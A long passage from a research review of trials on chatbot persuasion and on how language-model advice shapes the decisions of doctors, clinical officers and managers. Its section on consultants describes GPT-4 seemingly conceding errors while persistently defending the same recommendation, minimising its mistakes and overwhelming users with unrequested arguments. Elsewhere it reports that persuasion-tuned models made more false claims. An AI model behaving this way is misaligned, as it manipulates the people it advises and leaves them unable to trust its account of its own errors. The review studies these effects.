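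The best evidence that chatbots can persuade comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three tested opinions:

1. Participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics.
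3. The two sides exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.
4. Participants rated the proposal again.

The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the unrelated chat.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
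|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
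| AI models | 6 | Written instructions | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was small and could have been due to chance.

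The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6).

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Those who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more on average than people who'd had an unrelated chat, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more.

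These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

The comparison also favoured the AI in one respect, because human persuaders couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, but a real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results can't be extended to a consultant whom a client has known for years.

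### Facts, training and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the model's instructions raised it by up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a model that moved opinion by 10 points would move it by up to 15.1 points after post-training, or up to 12.7 with different instructions. Both had a larger effect than the model's size or how closely it tailored its arguments to the listener.

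The same methods made the models less accurate. The more persuasive versions made more factual claims, and more of them were wrong. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when its instructions called for a lot of information and 78% of the time with other instructions.

In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

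The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, and slowing the AI down changed the speed and length of its messages along with the number of claims.

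Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The number of arguments alone should do little to persuade a cardiologist who knows that two facts settle the question. A long list could still persuade a specialist, though, if it includes an argument they consider relevant.

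### Tailoring an argument to the listener

The trials conflict on whether tailoring an argument to the listener's profile makes it more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4 in several short rounds. Some opponents received the participant's sociodemographic details, such as age and education, and the topics varied in how strongly people held opinions on them.

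In an early version of the paper, with 820 participants, people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If the chance with a human were 50%, this would raise it to about 64%. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that tailoring helped, but the two comparisons with humans don't test it directly, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not even when the difference between them could be due to chance.

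The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was about 90 times as large and found only a small benefit from tailoring. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, notes that other studies also found little or no effect, and concludes that supporting a claim with relevant facts matters more than psychological tricks. Argyle (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schools, and found that neither tailoring nor conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The conversation result conflicts with the Hackenburg study, where conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did, according to The Decoder.

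The amount of detail in the profile could explain part of the disagreement. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that separates the kinds of personal information an AI system can collect from the ways it can use it. Someone's age is little help in predicting which argument will convince them, but a year of their stored conversations might help a good deal.

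Researchers also disagree about whether models persuade better than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference overall. Those studies used earlier models, while the 2026 experiments used newer ones with a strategy that had worked in earlier trials. The 2026 results are a better guide to what chatbots can do when someone sets them up to persuade, and the meta-analysis is closer to what they did without much preparation.

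### Consultants who challenged a chatbot

The closest evidence on business decisions comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of management consultants at Boston Consulting Group by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and their co-authors. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse financial data and interview notes from a fictitious company with several clothing brands, and had to recommend one brand for investment. The researchers chose a problem beyond GPT-4's abilities so that the consultants would have errors to find.

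In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports that researchers logged 4,339 prompts and identified 14 persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. They grouped the tactics under Aristotle's three headings of credibility, logic and emotion. Consultants challenged GPT-4 by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies, or arguing for a different answer.

The following exchange combines the sequence Walsh describes with lines from different conversations. GPT-4 recommends a brand, and the consultant asks it to justify the choice. It responds with unrequested statistics and comparisons, all supporting the same brand. When the consultant objects again, GPT-4 apologises and writes, "You are correct in your assessment", but doesn't change its recommendation. The consultant then questions the figures. GPT-4 presents the error as minor, shows new calculations, describes the work as something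 "we" are doing, and recommends the same brand again.

GPT-4 agreed with the consultants' objections but kept its conclusion. This is compatible with the evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and a consultant could easily feel that GPT-4 had taken the objection into account. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm consultants and lead them to set aside their own judgment.

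Walsh puts the sample at 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. Probably 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to check its answers. The 4,339 prompts average 18 each for 244 people, which seems more plausible than 60 each for 72. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a company blog post, counts 132 attempts to check an answer, which would be 3% of all prompts. If these figures are right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4, so any influence it had on them came from its ordinary answers rather than its replies to objections.

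The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how its replies affected the consultants. Classifying tactics doesn't show how many consultants gave in, or whether they would have resisted a shorter reply. Persistent consultants also receive more replies, so long conversations will contain more tactics even if the replies don't become more forceful.

Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend their analysis against a professor. If the recommendation was sound, GPT-4 gave good advice by defending it. The researchers fault GPT-4 for defending its answers whether or not they were right, when a consultant couldn't tell the difference from the replies. Newer models may concede more readily or just argue better.

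### From persuasion trials to professional advice

Doctors and managers differ from the participants in these trials in several ways, not all of which make them harder to persuade.

The trials gave the model a conclusion to argue for, whereas a doctor who asks about a drug usually does not. This difference seems to matter a great deal. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to advise rather than raise money, and people who received its advice gave no more than people who received none. The two donation experiments also used different models and sums, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference in results.

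However, models in the trials were most persuasive when instructed to provide information, and chatbots do that in reply to almost any question. If a doctor asks which of two blood thinners to prescribe, and the answer gives ten facts in favour of one and two in favour of the other, the effect could be much the same as if someone had told the chatbot to promote the first drug. Nobody chose which drug to favour, so the direction depends on the model's training and on how the doctor words the question. If the wording reveals which drug the doctor prefers, the answer may only strengthen that preference.

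Expertise gives some protection. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowing more removed less than a quarter of the lead. The participants were members of the public with opinions on policy, and specialists know much more than even the most informed of them. But specialists can be misled too. The radiologists accepted about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning.

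A change of opinion also has to be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a manager will close a factory only if their support for closure is above 50 on a 100-point scale. A 13-point increase would change the decision of a manager who starts at 40, but not that of one who starts at 20. In the trials, 48% of people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. But they faced no consequences for changing sides on a policy question in an online study, while a manager who closes the wrong factory may lose their job.

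Most of the persuasive effect had worn off within ten months, so a chatbot's case for a merger may have lost much of its force by the time the board votes, unless the manager goes back to the chatbot. A doctor signs a prescription within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade. Wardle (2026) criticises research on using chatbots to counter false beliefs for relying on short-term changes of attitude, which she considers too narrow to explain how such persuasion works, but a short-term measure may be about right for a doctor's prescription.

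People who ask for advice may also be easier to persuade than the participants in the trials, because they often have no existing opinion for an argument to overcome.

Experts can check a chatbot's claims, which most participants in the trials had little reason to do, but checking takes time. If each claim takes two minutes to look up, checking the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take 74 minutes, while checking a coached debater's claims would take about nine. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers a mathematical account of why persuasion has been laborious for people: finding a persuasive message is computationally hard, but taking one in is easy. Someone with 30 facts could combine them in more than a billion ways. A lawyer or salesperson tries a few combinations, whereas a model can easily produce a new one for each objection.

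An expert doesn't need to check every claim, however. If 22% of the claims are wrong, as with GPT-4o under ordinary instructions, checking three at random gives about a 53% chance of finding an error. At the 38% error rate of the information-heavy version, the chance is about 76%. A doctor can do better by checking only the claims the recommendation depends on, such as the kidney function at which a dose becomes unsafe, and will recognise some errors without looking anything up.

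How the doctor responds to an error matters more than finding it. A doctor who drops the recommendation, or works out the dose again from the guideline, has used the check well. One who reports the error to the chatbot may get an apology and new reasons for the same dose, each of which takes another two minutes to check. Walsh recommends that employees check facts outside the chat, and that firms use other AI systems to criticise the first one's answers. A second system would spot some errors with less effort than a person, but it would also give the doctor more arguments to weigh.

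## How chatbots change the decisions of doctors and managers

A doctor who accepts more of a chatbot's advice adopts more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. Whether the doctor's decisions improve overall depends on how often the chatbot is right, how often the doctor would be right alone, and how often the doctor notices the chatbot's mistakes. Researchers have measured parts of this in trials since 2023.

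### When more weight is good

Suppose an adviser suggests a diagnosis in 100 cases and is right in 90, while a doctor working alone would be right in 75. The doctor always follows correct advice, follows incorrect advice 30% of the time, and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

1. In the 90 cases with right advice, the doctor gets all 90 right.
2. In the 10 cases with wrong advice, the doctor follows it in 3 and gets those wrong.
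3. The doctor decides the other 7 alone and gets 5.25 right on average.

If a chatbot gives correct advice in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor alone would get 75 right, a doctor who follows all the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice decides 7 cases alone and gets 95.25 right in total. A doctor who follows 80% of the wrong advice decides only 2 cases alone and gets 91.5 right, which is nearly four fewer but still 16.5 more than without the chatbot. These two rates are close to the ones Spitzer and colleagues measured when radiologists saw GPT-4's reasoning or its ranked lists.

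If the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases, the doctor alone is right in a share *d*, and the doctor follows wrong advice in a share *f*, the share of cases the doctor gets right is:

a + (1 − a) × (1 − f) × d

The table applies this to weaker advisers, with the same doctor.

| Cases in 100 the adviser gets right | Doctor follows 30% of wrong advice | Doctor follows 80% of wrong advice | Doctor alone |
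|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 75 |
| 75 | 88.1 | 78.8 | 75 |
| 60 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 75 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 57.5 | 75 |

The doctor who follows 80% of wrong advice benefits from an adviser only if the adviser is right in at least 71 cases, while 48 are enough for the more selective doctor.

These thresholds are low because the doctor in the example never rejects right advice, unlike real doctors. If the doctor follows only half of the 90 right answers and decides the other 45 cases alone, the total drops from 95.25 to 84. That drop is three times the drop from following 80% of wrong advice instead of 30%. When an adviser is accurate, rejecting right advice can therefore lower the total more than following wrong advice.

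The example also assumes that the doctor does as well on the cases the adviser gets wrong as on the others, but hard cases are often hard for both. If the doctor alone would get only 40% of those ten cases right, the two totals become 92.8 and 90.8, so resisting wrong advice matters less. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, although missing a heart attack is much worse than misnaming a rash.

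Relying on an adviser may also make doctors worse at working alone. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall.

### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known early trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial gave 50 American doctors, 24 of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

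Doctors who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, which could also be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

The doctors with GPT-4 therefore closed only two points of the 18-point gap between the unaided doctors and the model. They seem to have made little use of it, rather than relying on it too much. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the researchers had carefully written a prompt for the model, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. Some may have asked it only for isolated facts, as did most of the clinicians Rahdari and colleagues observed.

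In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh's team asked 92 doctors what to do for a patient rather than what was wrong. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual references, and took about two minutes longer per case. This time, GPT-4 alone did no better than the doctors who used it. The benefit may have been larger than in the first trial because a treatment plan has many parts, so a doctor can add useful parts of the chatbot's answer without giving up their own view.

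Neither trial recorded what the doctors would have decided before they saw any advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, came closer to the judge-advisor design. Their 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, made their decisions, and could then revise them with GPT-4's help. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. No group revised its answers without GPT-4, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. Still, the doctors were willing to change their minds after committing to an answer.

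### Trials with planted errors

These trials tested advice that was mostly good. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 that deliberately included bad advice. Its 44 doctors, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and checking their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary references and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, and left the recommendations unchanged for the rest.

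| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14.0 points (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was probably larger than this average on the three cases with flawed advice, because the advice on the other three was sound. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

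The training didn't prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because every doctor had taken the course. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT. An adviser that is wrong in half of all cases is far worse than current chatbots are on ordinary questions, and even with such an adviser, the doctors may have done about as well as they would have alone. The trial is good evidence that doctors follow wrong advice, as radiologists did with made-up mammogram ratings, but weaker evidence that they would be better off without a chatbot.

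A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. It had 72 doctors with training in AI, and three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. This time all the doctors received the flawed advice. Half of them also received a warning in two parts:

- a note on how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, to set their expectations
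- an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three language models from different developers

The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light probably accounted for much of the difference, because it showed which cases needed a closer look.

The remedy may work less well outside the trial. The researchers put the errors in by hand, so the three rating models were unlikely to share them. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may well make the same one and show a green light. A doctor who has come to trust the light might then check even less than before.

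### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Written cases give the doctor all the relevant facts at once. In a real consultation, the doctor has to find them by asking. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that helps with this. It worked as follows:

1. A Spanish family doctor spoke with a simulated patient, whose part a language model played. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases.
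2. In a random half of the consultations, approximately, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, along with more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.
3. In the others, the doctor had no help, and the assistant produced its suggestions in the background without showing them.
4. The doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family doctors judged without knowing whether the assistant had helped.

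Thirteen doctors completed 260 consultations. At least one of their diagnoses was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

Because the researchers hid the assistant's suggestions from some doctors, they could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own, which most trials don't measure. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it submitted the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. The 55.8% adherence rate therefore greatly overstates the influence of the wrong suggestions, because many of these doctors would have made the same mistake anyway.

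Of every 100 doctors, 61 would have avoided the mistake without the suggestion. If seeing the mistake suggested didn't help anyone avoid it, the suggestions misled 17 of those 61, or about 28%. This is close to the lower rate in the 100-case example, but it is a rough estimate because the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

The study tested doctors on hard cases with simulated patients, and the doctors had agreed not to look anything up, so the benefit could be smaller in an ordinary clinic. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

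Advice that arrives before the consultation may have less effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers tested whether a program could tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors apparently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments, though this kind of test could have missed small changes in individual decisions.

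### Three kinds of decision support at Penda Health

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for about three years and aren't physicians, see most of its patients. Since 2019 the company has supported clinical decisions within the same record system, first with rules, then with a chatbot-like tool that answered on request, and then with automatic checks by a language model.

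| Version | Started | How the advice arrived | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2019–20 | Reminders for some common conditions | Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% |
| AI Consult 1 | February 2024 | At the press of a button | Used it in about half of visits by late 2024, and usually changed nothing |
| AI Consult 2 | January 2025 | Automatically, at several points in a visit | Followed most serious warnings at least in part |

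The figures for the rules come from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI. The 40% is a national baseline, and Penda ran other programmes to improve quality at the same time, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the rules. Still, simple reminders can evidently accompany a large change in what clinicians do. But the rules covered only a few conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in taking histories, diagnosing and treating.

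#### Advice on request

In the first version of AI Consult, a clinician pressed a button and chose the kind of feedback they wanted. The software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and displayed its answer. As with a chatbot, the clinician decided when to ask, but there was no conversation.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Korom and colleagues put it at about 60%, which may be a later figure, since use was still rising. Clinicians preferred short answers, asking for a one-paragraph summary in 61% of requests and the longest version in only 15%. Some used the tool only for complicated cases, and Obong'o and colleagues conclude that overconfident clinicians will tend not to ask even when advice would help.

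Clinicians who asked for advice rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But they often didn't act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. Clinicians had changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of them, made minor changes in 24% and made major changes in 13%. The reviewers judged 99% of the advice to be in line with local guidelines, so bad advice can't explain why clinicians changed so little. The review covered only the longest version of the advice, though, and clinicians may have acted more often on the summaries they usually asked for.

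In 547 consultations, the reviewers found a risk to the patient in the clinician's original notes. The clinician reduced or removed that risk after the advice in 118 of them (22%). The advice was potentially harmful in 115 consultations, and the clinician fully or partly adopted it in 67 (58%). On these figures, clinicians were more than twice as likely to follow potentially harmful advice as helpful advice.

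That comparison is probably misleading, because clinicians had to change their minds to follow helpful advice on a risky plan but often didn't have to for harmful advice. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who keeps such a plan counts as having adopted harmful advice, even though the plan hasn't changed. In absolute numbers, the advice helped clinicians remove or reduce more risks than they adopted from it.

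#### Automatic checks

Penda concluded that it couldn't rely on clinicians to ask for advice. In the second version of its tool, GPT-4o checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the plan unchanged. The red warning works like a conventional alert, except that a language model triggers it and writes the text.

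Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the software. The software also ran for the rest without showing its warnings, so the researchers knew which ones those clinicians would have seen. In the first month, the warnings made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red warning unresolved.

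Penda then sped up the software and had respected colleagues coach clinicians at each clinic. Managers told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, as clinicians began to avoid the problems in advance.

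Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had access, then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, after the campaign had begun, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues report that access prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without access and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%.

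The result probably reflects the campaign as much as the model. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The physicians rated the written notes, and a tool that reminds clinicians to write things down will improve notes even if care stays the same. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study of its own model and took part in the analysis.

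#### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial of the automatic checks at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the checks, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

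Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the checks and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the checks, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the group with the checks and 24 in the other. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figures are strong evidence of an effect.

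The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a modest but useful benefit is still possible. When physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits, they were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the group with the checks. Similarly, in the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, older decision-support systems modestly improved what clinicians did but showed no significant gain in patients' health.

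A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and what the clinicians did about them.

| | Share of the 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|
| Panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it in part | 57.3% |
| Clinician didn't follow it | 23.2% |
| Panel considered the clinician's response justified | 28.4% |

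For Penda's red warnings, the closest figure to an override rate is 23.2%, far below the 90% or more that several hospitals report for drug alerts. But the two kinds of alert differ in much more than who or what wrote them. Penda had spent months tuning the threshold for red warnings and had coached its staff to respond. The override rate would also be about 80% if only full compliance counted as following a warning.

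The two systems differ more clearly in the quality of their advice. In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers found only 7.3% of drug alerts relevant and thought most of the doctors' responses, mainly overrides, were right. At Penda, the panel thought most warnings were sound but most of the clinicians' responses were not, presumably mainly because clinicians followed good advice only in part. Penda's clinicians therefore had less reason than the Seoul doctors to resist the warnings, but in the panel's judgment they still gave them too little weight.

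### Managers and entrepreneurs

In business, researchers can sometimes check a decision against what happened later. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders did this in an experiment described in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025). More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chip company Nvidia and forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed the question with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again.

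The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts were more accurate. ChatGPT's detailed answers may have made its users feel better informed than they were, while colleagues with different forecasts gave the others a reason to doubt their own. But every forecast was for Nvidia's share price, which can jump in any month. If it had risen sharply, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two kinds of advice moved people in opposite directions than that either kind generally leads to more accurate forecasts.

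In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in their experiment. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who had it, compared with those who didn't, completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

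The researchers designed another task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. It was the same kind of clothing-brand problem that Randazzo and colleagues used to study GPT-4's persuasive tactics. Without AI, about 84% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, between 60% and 70% did, and those who had also been trained to use it did worse than those who hadn't. If GPT-4 had always recommended the wrong brand, these figures would mean that it misled between 17% and 29% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right. It was probably right some of the time, so the true share may be higher. The consultants' written recommendations still got better marks with GPT-4, so a client reading them would have had little warning that more of them were wrong.

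The two tasks looked about equally hard, so a consultant who had just done well with GPT-4 on one had no obvious reason to distrust it on the other. GPT-4's accuracy differed between the tasks, but the consultants couldn't see the difference.

The effect of advice also depends on who receives it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. On average, access to the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been doing badly lost roughly 8% to 10%.

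The difference may arise because weaker owners asked about harder problems or chose less suitable suggestions from the answers. It doesn't come from their ignoring the advice, since both groups asked for it. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales may be told to cut prices and advertise more, which can help a shop with healthy margins but ruin one without them. Owners who get the same answer therefore need to know whether their own margins can support it.

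All three experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on the brand problem. The gains might be smaller on the other two, because no model can reliably predict a share price, and a better model still has only the information that a struggling owner gives it about the business.

### Chatbots compared with older tools

Researchers rarely randomise the same decisions between a chatbot and an older tool. Most test what happens when they add a language model to whatever people already use, or when they change the advice it gives.

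| Study | Group with the language model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (2024) | GPT-4 and usual references | Usual references |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | ChatGPT's flawed recommendations | ChatGPT's unchanged recommendations |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Live assistant | No aids |
| Agweyu and colleagues, randomised trial | Automatic checks in the record system | The record system without the checks |
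| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | ChatGPT | Discussion with colleagues |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp | Standard business guide |

Only the last two studies replaced one source of advice with another, and neither alternative was software. Liu and Sinchaisri compared a municipal system with a personal assistant, but they used no live AI and paired each label with different tasks. Penda used all three kinds of support in the same clinics, but introduced them one after another and changed the content, coaching and model along the way.

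Some researchers have combined a language model with an older tool instead. Shashikumar and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, added one to a sepsis alert called COMPOSER (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction*, 2025). When the alert's own model was unsure, the language model read the patient's notes for signs of conditions that resemble sepsis. The combined system caught 72% of sepsis cases, and 53% of its alerts were right. It performed better than the original alert alone. In Michigan, 12% of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were right, though the two tests used different patients and methods. Doctors would see the same kind of alert as before, with fewer false alarms, but the accuracy figures don't show how they responded.

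*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language model as an alternative to rule-based drug alerts. Pharmacists in Singapore looked for prescribing errors in invented cases, with and without the model. Together, the pharmacists and the model identified 61% of the errors, more than either did alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists with the model were about one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists without it. But no group used rule-based alerts, so the study can't show which tool would have caught more errors or which pharmacists would have heeded more often.

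Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, directly compared DXplain, a diagnostic program from the 1980s, with 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. They gave each system the same 36 difficult, unpublished cases, and each produced 25 possible diagnoses per case.

| | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
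| Correct diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |

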